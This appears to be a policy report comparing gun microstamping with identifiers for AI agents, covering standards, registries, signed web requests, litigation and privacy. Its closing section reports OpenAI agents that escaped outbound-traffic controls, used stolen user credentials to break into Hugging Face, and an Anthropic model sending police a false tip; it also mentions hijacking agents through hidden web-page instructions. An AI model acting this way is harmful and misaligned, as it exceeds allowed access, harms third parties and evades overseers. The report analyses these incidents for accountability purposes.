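A person with common tools can remove a microstamp, and the gun will still fire. Owners can also replace the firing pin with an unmarked one, which some will do simply as ordinary maintenance. Any officer who handles a gun can see that its serial number is missing, but a missing microstamp would usually go unnoticed until somebody examined a spent case or took the gun apart.

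Supporters reply that most criminals won't bother to tamper with a microstamp. The Smoking Gun cites a 2015 study of Chicago crime guns in which only 5.4% of the guns taken from alleged gang members had obliterated serial numbers. This is evidence that many offenders neglect an obvious precaution, but it may understate how many would tamper with a microstamp. A serial number mostly endangers the straw purchaser, and only if police get hold of the gun. A microstamp would be left at the scene of nearly every shooting with a semi-automatic pistol, so the shooter would have a stronger reason to stop the gun from making one. California's 2023 law makes it a crime to modify a pistol to stop it microstamping.

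The NRA has also suggested that criminals would collect spent cases at shooting ranges and plant them at crime scenes. The Smoking Gun calls this extremely unlikely, because the planted cases would have to match the crime gun's calibre and make, and the shooter would have to pick up the real ones. That is probably right for most shootings, which involve little planning. But a planted case could still do serious damage, because it would lead police to an innocent buyer, and they might be quite confident in the lead.

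### California's finding and the federal letter

On 18 July 2025, California's Department of Justice found microstamping technologically viable, meaning that an engraved pin can stamp a unique set of characters on the cartridge cases a pistol fires. New Jersey had reached a similar conclusion in February 2024.

A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed much of the same evidence and was far less encouraging. Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, had asked NIST in February 2026 to assess the technology. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, replied in a seven-page letter dated 12 August. The letter summarised other people's studies, because NIST had done no research of its own on microstamping and had none under way.

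NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes the letter at length. NIST wrote that legibility is inconsistent and varies with the gun and the ammunition. Pins wear, and residue from powder and primers can fill the engraving. NIST described the technology as "highly susceptible to deliberate circumvention" and saw no realistic way to stop people from defacing or replacing the pin. It added that a trace to the original buyer may not lead to the offender.

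Cat Outdoors reports that NIST's letter also acknowledged legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds and the favourable findings in both states. The letter's most important criticism was that nobody has run a large, independent, blind trial, in which examiners would read codes without knowing the right answers. The existing studies used few observers and one manufacturer's stamps. According to NIST, these limits "currently preclude reliable estimates for error rates under real-world conditions".

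NIST concluded that there is "significant disagreement" about whether microstamping is viable. If the error rate is unknown, it could turn out to be low or high. NSSF, which opposes microstamping, went further and concluded from the letter that it "just doesn't work", in a summary that Bearing Arms reprinted.

California also asked a different question from NIST. It asked whether an engraved pin can mark a case, and the tests since 2006 leave little doubt that it can. NIST considered how reliable the marks would be across many guns and brands of ammunition, and when owners are uncooperative. NIST's question matters more to a police force deciding whether to rely on a code. The two findings are compatible, but California's alone is a weak basis for a mandate.

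People on both sides asked for a larger trial long ago. Fred Tulleners, one of the Davis researchers, wanted to test about 3,000 firing pins in a wider range of guns, according to UC Davis' *Corrected*, a university news release. In 2008 the National Academies committee that advised against a national image database described microstamping as "promising" and wanted more research on its durability, according to UC Davis' *Gun microstamping needs more testing*. NSSF (2010) backed a bill for a federal study, though it had already decided that the study would show microstamping to be flawed. A trial using new and worn pins from several makers, and examiners who did not know the codes, would settle much of the argument about legibility, but it would not show how many offenders would change the pin.

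### California's first mandate, 2007 to 2023

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the Crime Gun Identification Act in October 2007. It required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a code on the cartridge case in at least two places, starting in 2010. A model had to meet this requirement, along with others such as drop tests, before it could go on California's roster of handguns certified for sale. Pistols already on the roster could stay there without microstamping.

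The act was delayed for more than three years because the state first had to certify that the technology was available to more than one maker free of patent restrictions. Lizotte and Ohar had offered a royalty-free licence in 2007 and meant to let their patent lapse. In 2012 the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, paid a $555 fee to keep the patent alive. Its chairman said this was "a lot cheaper" than going to court. The patent expired anyway, and in May 2013 Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, announced that the requirement was in force.

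Gun makers responded by not submitting new models. Smith & Wesson announced in January 2014 that it "does not and will not include microstamping in its firearms" and would sell fewer guns in California as a result. The companies went on selling the older models, but by NSSF's count the roster shrank from 953 pistols in 2013 to 497 in November 2020.

In 2020 the legislature cut the requirement from two marks to one, starting in July 2022. It also required the state to remove three older models from the roster for every new one it added. This was meant to reduce the number of exempt pistol models, but no models would be removed under the rule unless a new one was added.

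### The lawsuits over impossibility and the Second Amendment

NSSF sued in state court, arguing that compliance was impossible and citing a maxim in California's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. In 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled against NSSF in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California*. The court held that judges may use the maxim to interpret a statute, and sometimes to excuse a person from complying, but not to strike the statute down. It did not decide whether manufacturers could build a compliant pistol.

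The Second Amendment Foundation and Calguns challenged the roster requirements in a federal case, *Pena v. Lindley*. The chief executives of Ruger and Smith & Wesson said in declarations that complying with the microstamping requirement was impossible. James Debney of Smith & Wesson said the law required the technology "to perform at a level that it cannot". The Ninth Circuit upheld the roster requirements in 2018, with one of the three judges dissenting on microstamping.

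After the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision changed the test for gun laws, the NRA's California affiliate and several gun owners brought a new challenge in *Boland v. Bonta*. In March 2023 Judge Cormac Carney issued a preliminary injunction against three of the roster's requirements: microstamping, an indicator showing when a round is in the chamber, and a mechanism that stops the pistol from firing without its magazine. No pistol on the market had all three. The state appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit to let it keep enforcing the other two requirements in the meantime, but not microstamping, and the court agreed.

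The roster then began to grow again, and in September 2026 the state added 25 models, none of which had to microstamp. Makers have evidently been willing to design pistols for California's remaining rules, so the microstamping requirement was probably the main thing keeping new models out.

### The 2023 law and its conditional start in 2028

In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 452, which took microstamping out of the roster rules and made it a separate requirement for dealers. According to the California Department of Justice's guide *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, before the requirement could take effect, the department had to find the technology viable, publish performance standards and start taking licence applications from companies that want to make engraved pins. A laboratory certified by the department must test each applicant's samples in a pistol.

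By 1 July 2027 the department must decide whether licensed companies sell the pins at commercially reasonable prices, and whether buyers can readily find microstamping pistols in California. If either is true, the mandate can go ahead. From 1 January 2028 dealers could then sell a newly made or newly delivered semi-automatic pistol only if it is certified as microstamping. Pistols already in dealers' stock would be exempt.

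The old law relied entirely on the gun makers. Under the new one, a dealer or gunsmith can fit a licensed pin and certify the pistol without the maker's help. The new law also covers existing models, so makers can no longer avoid the requirement by selling designs from before 2013.

No company is publicly known to have a licence to make the pins. The department's guide explains how to apply but names no licensee. The law also told the department to give grants or contracts to at least one licensed company by 1 July 2026. Edwards (2026), in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, an article for Bearing Arms, found no announcement of a grant or contract in early August. The attorney general usually publicises such steps, so the department probably hadn't awarded any. Edwards notes that the law has no penalty for missing the deadline and thinks the lapse probably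 doesn't void the mandate. But without a licensed supplier, the department would have trouble concluding in 2027 that the pins are on sale at a reasonable price.

### How many shootings the mandate could reach

Even if the duty starts on time, most pistols in California will have no microstamp for years. Owners will keep the ones they have, and traffickers can bring unmarked pistols from other states. The mandate also doesn't cover revolvers or rifles. It covers semi-automatic pistols, which made up 68% of the crime guns that police recovered and traced from 2017 to 2021.

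But police recover many crime guns soon after their sale, so a mandate could cover a noticeable share of shootings within a few years.

Invented but reasonable numbers can illustrate how the losses would combine. Suppose that a few years after 2028, 30% of the pistols that leave cases at crime scenes had an engraved pin when sold, and 90% of those pins are still in place and intact. Suppose examiners can read enough of the code 90% of the time, and 90% of readable codes lead to a sales record. Police would then get a buyer's name in about 22% of these shootings. Perfect legibility would raise the figure only to 24%, while doubling the share of marked pistols would raise it to 44%. Poor legibility, long a subject of argument, may therefore be one of the smaller losses, at least for pistols that perform like the better ones in Chumbley's study.

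A buyer's name in 22% of such cases could still be useful, especially after a pistol's first shooting, when the federal network of crime-scene images can't help. But many of the names would belong to theft victims and straw purchasers, as with ordinary traces.

### New York and New Jersey

New York passed its microstamping law in June 2022, ten years after it closed its image database. The law requires a state agency, the Division of Criminal Justice Services, to investigate whether the technology is viable. If the agency certifies that it is, dealers may not sell semi-automatic pistols without microstamping starting four years later. In February 2025 the agency was still asking outside parties for information about viability, according to Giffords' *Microstamping/Ballistic Identification in New York*.

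New Jersey chose a much milder law, also in 2022. It creates a roster of approved microstamping pistols. Once a model is on the roster and commercially available, every dealer must offer at least one for sale. Buyers get a rebate of 10%, up to $30. Dealers can still sell ordinary pistols.

New Jersey's approach costs little and bans nothing, but it depends on the gun industry. Only the manufacturer, or someone acting with the consent of the manufacturer or its authorised distributor or dealer, can submit a pistol for approval. When the state invited anyone with a microstamping gun to present it for testing, only TACLABS responded. Buyers would also have little reason to choose a microstamping pistol, since the feature helps police trace the owner, and $30 may not be enough to change that.

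### Whether makers were unable or unwilling

The two sides' cost estimates differ by a factor of at least 20. Lizotte puts the cost at $3 to $10 a gun, and Laser Light Technologies, an engraving firm, estimates $0.50 to $3. NSSF says prices would rise by well over $200. The Smoking Gun says NSSF has never shown how it arrived at that number, which it was already using in 2012.

The Davis researchers, who had less at stake than either side, estimated that engraving the firing pin of every handgun sold in California would cost about $8 per pin in the first year and under $2 after that, which is close to the inventors' estimate. NSSF cites the team's advice against a mandate but not its cost estimate.

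Engraving is only part of the expense, however. Chumbley and colleagues warned that there is more to microstamping than "blasting a number" onto a pin with a laser, and NSSF argues that makers would have to adapt the process to every model. Someone would also have to test and certify the pistols, replace worn pins and maintain the records. NIST found that nobody had priced the national database that microstamping would need. The full cost per gun is therefore probably above $10, but NSSF has given no public reason to believe it is above $200.

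The industry's feasibility objection to the 2007 law was stronger than the industry's critics acknowledge. The law required marks in two places, and the Davis team had tested only the firing pin. According to UC Davis' *Firearms Microstamping Feasible but Variable, Study Finds*, Tulleners cautioned that a second mark needed further assessment because the code had transferred poorly to brass in the rimfire pistol. A maker could reasonably have doubted that it could meet the two-mark requirement on every pistol it sold.

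That argument became much weaker in July 2022, when the rule began requiring only one mark. But makers had less than nine months under the easier rule before Judge Carney's injunction. That was too little time to design and certify a new pistol, so their refusal during that period is little evidence either way.

There is stronger evidence that gun makers did not want to try. Smith & Wesson said it would not microstamp, which goes further than saying that it could not. Remington threatened in 2012 to reconsider its presence in New York if the state passed a mandate. The makers also lost relatively little by refusing, since they could keep selling hundreds of older models in California. A company that succeeded would have weakened the industry's lawsuit and helped bring in a requirement that its customers disliked. Each maker therefore had good reason to wait even if the engineering was manageable.

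Both explanations are probably partly true. The tests suggest that makers could have fitted many centrefire pistols with firing pins that usually leave a readable code, at a modest cost for the engraving itself, but they do not show that every model could have met the original two-mark standard.

California's current law may provide a better test, because it no longer depends on gun makers' cooperation. If a licensed company offers pins for popular pistols at around $10 and they pass the state's laboratory tests, it will be hard to claim that microstamping is unworkable. If no company does, the reason may be technical or commercial. Few firms will invest in making the part when nobody has to buy it until 2028 and the mandate cannot start until somebody is already selling the part or pistols fitted with it.

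## Identifiers for AI agents: proposals, standards and use so far

Deployers gain little by issuing agent IDs until services ask for them, and services gain little by asking until many agents have them. A similar problem is holding up microstamping in California. Even so, researchers have worked out designs in some detail, and at least one large AI company already signs its agent's requests to websites.

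### An ID for each instance

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to every instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot roughly means every chat session. The ID is a string with one part shared by all instances of the system and another part unique to the instance. It also contains or links to attributes, meaning any information useful to someone dealing with the agent. They suggest starting with a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances. They would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's agent connects to critical infrastructure.

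Existing identifiers do less than agent IDs would. Many services give each customer an access token, a secret code that software presents with its requests. If an agent floods a service with spam, the service can revoke its token, but the agent can move to another service, where it has a different token. If both services had received the same agent ID, both could report the agent to its deployer, which could then shut it down.

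The links between instances matter most when agents create other agents. In Chan and colleagues' scam-call example, a user's agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several deployers. Each sub-agent makes calls through a phone company, which stores the sub-agent's ID with its record of each call. When victims complain, police follow the link from that ID to the agent that created the sub-agent, and that agent's deployer can look up the user. The search stops at the first party that kept no record, just as a gun trace does when it passes from maker to wholesaler to dealer.

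Users can break the links fairly easily. A user could paste an old conversation into a new session, which the deployer would treat as unrelated. A user could also write a program that combines the answers of two hosted agents and acts on them. Neither deployer would detect this third agent. Deployers could look for similar inputs across a customer's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think this is so invasive that it should be reserved for high-stakes uses.

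### What a signature proves

An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a service, forge a new one, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures are the main defence. A deployer creates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

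Suppose a deployer signs an ID that gives its agent a $100 spending limit. An attacker who changes the limit to $10,000 can't compute a matching signature, so the service will detect the change. (Chan and colleagues rely here on the encryption that already protects web traffic in transit, which also prevents such changes.) The service will also detect an ID forged in the deployer's name if it knows the deployer's real public key, which a trusted third party may need to vouch for.

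It is harder to stop an attacker from using a genuine ID with the wrong agent, because a copied ID keeps its valid signature. This is like moving an engraved firing pin to a second pistol. The deployer can address this by signing the ID together with a particular request or output, so that the signature doesn't work with any other. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements to media files, as a model. But if an attacker steals the private key, their signatures will look genuine until the deployer cancels it.

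A valid signature also doesn't show that the information in the ID is true. The deployer might lie or neglect to update it. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card would have passed every check but described an older model.

The software behind a valid ID can also change. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what its registered model should do. That might catch a crude swap, but even an unchanged agent can behave differently over time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a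 credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, and the agent will still present its valid ID.

These limits are most serious for a service that has to decide in advance whether to trust an agent. An investigator who wants a name can still use an ID that leads to a deployer with good records, even if the system card is out of date or somebody has swapped the model.

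### A registry that can name the principal

In a more recent proposal, a third-party registry would hold the link between an agent and its principal, instead of the deployer. The proposal came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described it later that month. Each agent would register, tie itself to a principal, and get a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" in return. In identity systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same agent, so services can't combine their records to follow it. Only the registry could connect the identifiers to each other and to a name.

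The registry would also hold an agent profile, which lists the agent's components, whom it acts for, what it may do and who approved those permissions. The agent might let a service see only part of the profile. Checks would be optional, and more extensive when the risk was higher. A service could ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.

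Suppose Maya, a photographer, wants an agent to find and buy her a used lens. She registers the agent, and the registry verifies her identity and stores her name. The profile records that she has authorised the agent to spend up to $1,000 this week. She lets shops see that limit but not her name.

The agent finds a lens for $900 and gives the shop its identifier. The shop might not have checked anything for a $15 lens cap, but at this price it asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend that much. The registry confirms both, and the shop sells the lens and stores the identifier with the order.

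Three weeks later, the owner of the card used for the payment reports it stolen. The payment record leads only to the theft victim. The shop gives the agent's identifier to the police, who get a court order, and the registry tells them that the agent's principal is Maya. She may have used the stolen card herself, somebody may have hijacked her agent, or she may have let a friend use her registration. The police now have a person to question, as they do after most successful gun traces.

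In this case the shop probably had a delivery address too, so the identifier may have added little. An identifier would help more when an agent leaves no address or payment record, for example when it sends threatening messages or posts false reviews.

The proposal is only an outline and leaves several conditions of a successful trace unsettled. It does not specify how carefully a registry must verify a principal or how long it must keep the link. It is also unclear about who may ask for a name. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate and write that counterparties and third parties could send requests to the registry "as necessary". For sensitive data, however, they suggest escrow, with a neutral party releasing the data only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm. Escrow would protect principals better, but a shop with an angry customer could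 use the more open version the same day.

Hadfield and colleagues emphasise that the scheme needs no new law or government body, because industry could build it from existing and proposed standards. That would make it quicker to start but easier to avoid. A thief with a stolen card has no reason to register an agent unless shops turn away unregistered agents.

### Signed web requests, step by step

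Web Bot Auth is much simpler than either proposal and is already used by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. It applies parts of an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for users, signs its requests under the same standard.

The agent's operator first creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one. When a user asks the agent to compare hotel prices, for example, the agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of its request for a page on a hotel's site, then attaches the signature and a note of which key it used. The hotel's site, or a company such as Cloudflare working for it, looks up the published key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from the operator's agent and not from an impersonator. The site can then admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

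The older way to identify software is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program. Anyone can copy that line, whereas producing a cryptographic signature requires the private key.

The signature confirms that a request came from the ChatGPT agent, but not which user was behind it. It is like a maker's name on a gun with no serial number. To trace the user, the site would have to log the request and its time, and OpenAI would have to match that entry to a session in its own records. A signature from an unknown operator proves even less, because anybody can create a key and publish it.

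An unsigned request to a website also attracts less attention than a gun with a scratched-out serial number, because nearly every human visitor's browser sends unsigned requests too.

### Standards under way

Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an agent's whole life, from issuing its credentials to holding someone accountable for what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds details of the work in China. The table gives each project's status when these two reports appeared, in April and July.

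| Project | Responsible body | Content | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal programme on standards for agents | Launched in February |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Five areas for work | No guidance on implementation by April |
| AIMS | Individual contributors to the Internet Engineering Task Force | Credentials for agents, and rules for issuing and retiring them | Draft, with security sections unfinished in April |
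| Agent Identity Code and Agent Identity Management | China's National Technical Committee on Information Technology | Identifiers for instances, registration, issuing of credentials | In development in July |
| Central agent registration platform | Cyberspace Administration of China | Searchable entries on an agent's developer, abilities and certification | Called for in a 2026 guide |

Unlike the registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe, the Chinese platform would be centralised, and a government regulator is calling for it. The entries that Bengio and colleagues list cover the agent and its developer, so a search might not lead to the person who was using the agent.

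The Agent Name Service is a directory that helps agents find each other. Ramil and colleagues discuss it as part of a broader identity framework by Huang and others, in which an agent's entry includes a code computed from its model and an outside issuer vouches for the entry. Ramil and colleagues object that nothing checks whether the agent is still running that model, so an attacker who compromised the issuer could get a false entry approved.

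The largest gap for tracing is in delegation, when one agent passes work to another. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "Log in with Google" buttons, lets a user authorise an application to act for them. Otsuka and colleagues consider it adequate for one step of delegation but not for a chain. If Maya's shopping agent hired a bargaining agent, which then hired a payment agent, no standard in use would let the shop verify that the payment agent's authority came from Maya. Gun records similarly stop after the first retail sale.

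Many agents also sign in as if they were the user. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, argues that an agent should instead prove who it is and whom it acts for. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers are starting to support this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, supports credentials that show whom an agent acts for and what it may do.

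Bengio and colleagues find that work on agent infrastructure has converged most on attribution, and they describe current best practice as a combination of delegated authority, signatures and records kept by platforms. Otsuka and colleagues, however, conclude that the gaps are structural and that engineering alone will not close them. Part of the difference is that Otsuka and colleagues want an ID to help verify what an agent intends, which may well require new research. Finding a principal requires much less, and what is missing is mostly agreement and adoption. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists agent identity standards as a gap and notes that other safeguards depend on them.

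### How many agents identify themselves

The best count, from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely known agents and suggests that few identify themselves in a way a website could verify.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how they access websites and treat sites' restrictions | 16 |
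| Publish a stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |

The ChatGPT agent is the one that signs. These figures count products, so the share of agent traffic with a signature could be higher or lower than 1 in 30. The index also dates from February 2026, and companies have released many agents since. A lack of documentation doesn't prove that an agent hides what it is, but some developers advertise concealment. One example in the index is BrowserUse, which promotes its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

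Companies often fail to tell agents apart on their own systems too. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and others let them use an employee's login. If ten agents share a key, a log will show that one of them deleted a file but not which one. An outside investigator could still trace the deletion to the company, but the company might not be able to tell which agent did it or which employee's instructions led to it.

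According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties the agent's credentials to the environment in which it runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud offers an identity service for agents. These systems mainly control what a customer's agents can access, and they don't require an agent to identify itself to an unrelated website.

In July 2026, Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

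### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has pressed hardest for agents to identify themselves. It sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant broke its terms of service by using customers' password-protected accounts without disclosing that it was an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued.

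The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's analysis of how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but on the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

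The ruling is narrow. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog that published McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine more closely what the makers of such agents do for their users. A maker that does too much could become the legally responsible party, though nobody yet knows how much involvement that would take.

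Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. This could matter because the August ruling depended on how the judges understood Comet's traffic.

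Amazon had begun blocking another shopping agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse could shop. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

Amazon wants to know whether an agent is acting for the customer, so that it can decide whether to let the agent in. Neither dispute is about finding a responsible person, because Amazon already knows whose account an agent is using. Under the August ruling, that customer is the one accessing the site, at least under hacking law.

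The Muse case also shows that a service can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. But Amazon was looking for a well-known product from a large company, and a small operator's agent would be harder to spot.

The disputes show a weakness in any voluntary scheme. Services can easily refuse agents that identify themselves, so developers will hesitate to identify their agents unless doing so brings better access. Amazon's reasons for refusing agents are partly commercial. It complains that they bypass its personalised shopping pages, though customers who use an agent may prefer to skip those pages. The Ninth Circuit thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". If large services use IDs mainly to exclude competitors, developers will have good reason to omit them.

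### Privacy and surveillance

An ID that stayed the same everywhere would let services follow an agent from site to site, as advertisers follow people with cookies. Tracking an assistant that had worked for someone for months would reveal a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues expect that businesses and political campaigns would try to influence agents they recognised. They also worry that deployers would add user information to IDs because it seemed to predict fraud, and that services would then unfairly refuse some people. A deployer's database linking IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could force the deployer to reveal who was using an agent.

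Pairwise identifiers work well against tracking by services, but they do little against a government or hacker with access to the registry, which would hold every link. Gun-rights groups fear a register of owners for similar reasons, and only the settings on one ATF server had prevented searches by buyer. Escrow would help if the neutral party were independent and could refuse improper requests. Using several competing registries would also limit how much information each one held.

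Pairwise identifiers would also make investigators' work harder by hiding the kind of pattern that combined traces revealed in the Atlanta trafficking case. If one agent cheated 50 shops, each shop would have a different identifier for it and might see only one bad sale. The registry would have to collect complaints and look for patterns itself, a task Hadfield and colleagues don't assign to it.

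IDs for agents can also inconvenience people who don't use them, because if services treat agents and humans differently, humans may have to prove that they aren't agents. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want requirements to depend on the activity, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend only limited trials, in areas such as large payments and contact with people. Limiting IDs in this way seems sensible, since most of what agents do online is harmless and recording it would mainly create a privacy risk.

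### Lock-in

Requiring IDs gives power to the companies that issue and check them. Otsuka and colleagues find that products for agent identity already use incompatible formats and accept different issuers, so a customer who builds on one may find it hard to switch. They also list a "two-tiered web" as a risk of the OpenID Foundation's approach. Small developers would suffer most if a few large services accepted IDs only from a few large issuers.

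Common standards would reduce this risk, provided that any competent registry could join. Ramil and colleagues go further and propose that agents create their own identifiers from a pair of keys, with a shared ledger replacing the central registrar. Nobody could then deny an agent an identifier. But they assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so an identifier alone would not reveal who is behind an agent. They therefore add a signed delegation that ties each agent to a human. Somebody still has to verify who that human is, which makes it hard to combine open issuance with reliable identification.

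### Copied and merged agents

Unlike a gun, which has one frame, software can run as thousands of identical copies. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique unless its credentials are bound to particular hardware. Some agents also last only seconds, which makes long-lived credentials impractical. Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that can track an agent's ancestry and permissions whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

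Chan and colleagues have worked out some rules for when an agent keeps its ID and when it gets a new one. A session that a user saves and reopens would keep its ID, because its past incidents are still relevant. If a user asked for a new answer and continued the conversation from both versions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. An agent assembled from several others would get a new ID linked to all of them. These rules are workable when a deployer runs everything and can see the copying.

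Copying complicates judging an agent's character more than finding its principal. If Maya's agent makes 100 copies of itself and they all use its credentials, a trace of any copy still leads to Maya. The trace would not show which copy did the harm, which matters if an attacker hijacked only one. Merging is more difficult to handle, because two agents with different principals could combine into one that acts for both. A registry could record both names, but dividing responsibility between them would require further evidence and perhaps new law.

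### Lent IDs

A registered person could lend or rent out their ID. Chan and colleagues hope that people will hesitate to do this, since a borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. A registered person could also use their own ID to buy something and pass it on to someone else. Chan and colleagues compare this to buying alcohol for a minor and think it would be hard to prevent.

The deterrent would probably work for people who have an established business and need their ID. It would do little to stop someone who is paid $50 to register for the first time, as a straw purchaser might be paid to buy a gun. Registries could make this riskier by limiting how many agents a new principal may register. Unlike gun dealers, they can also withdraw what they issued, so they could cancel all of a person's IDs after serious misuse.

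### Users who run their own models

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 design doesn't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, without a deployer. If services began to require IDs, these users would be shut out or have to go through a deployer. Many of them have legitimate reasons, including privacy, for running a model themselves.

They suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. That would solve the problem of access, but it would not necessarily help tracing. Let's Encrypt verifies that an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. An agent ID issued in the same way would show only that somebody controlled a key. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose fits this case better, because a person can register an agent wherever it runs, if they are willing to give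 their name.

People who plan to do harm will not willingly give their agents IDs, so services have to require them. A phone company, for example, could require an ID before it gives an agent a line. This would make phone scams harder to run from a home computer, except for people who can borrow an ID or pass their agent off as human. But the requirement applies only when an agent asks for access, so an agent that breaks into a system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, never has to show an ID.

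## Tracing an AI agent that carried no identifier

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried no identifier, but the two companies traced them to OpenAI nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, using ordinary digital evidence and some luck. In a second case from July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website, and the police didn't learn where it came from for 81 days.

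### How two investigations met

The agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but this didn't identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company didn't know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

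OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, but that activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by trying to get stolen credentials revoked. The next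 day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack.

The matching credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because two unrelated attackers can steal the same password. The server name and the shared account made a coincidence very unlikely.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their work therefore adds little about how the companies made the connection a week later. OpenAI's version is probably reliable on this point, since Hugging Face has the rest of the evidence and could contradict it.

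### Whether an ID would have saved time

The agents got in partly by using Hugging Face users' credentials, which identified the people whose accounts were misused, much as a gun trace can end with a theft victim. An agent ID would have helped only if OpenAI's systems had attached it to all outgoing traffic. OpenAI had little reason to set that up for a test environment that was not supposed to have open internet access. The agents had also got around the controls on outgoing traffic, and might have got around a system for attaching IDs too.

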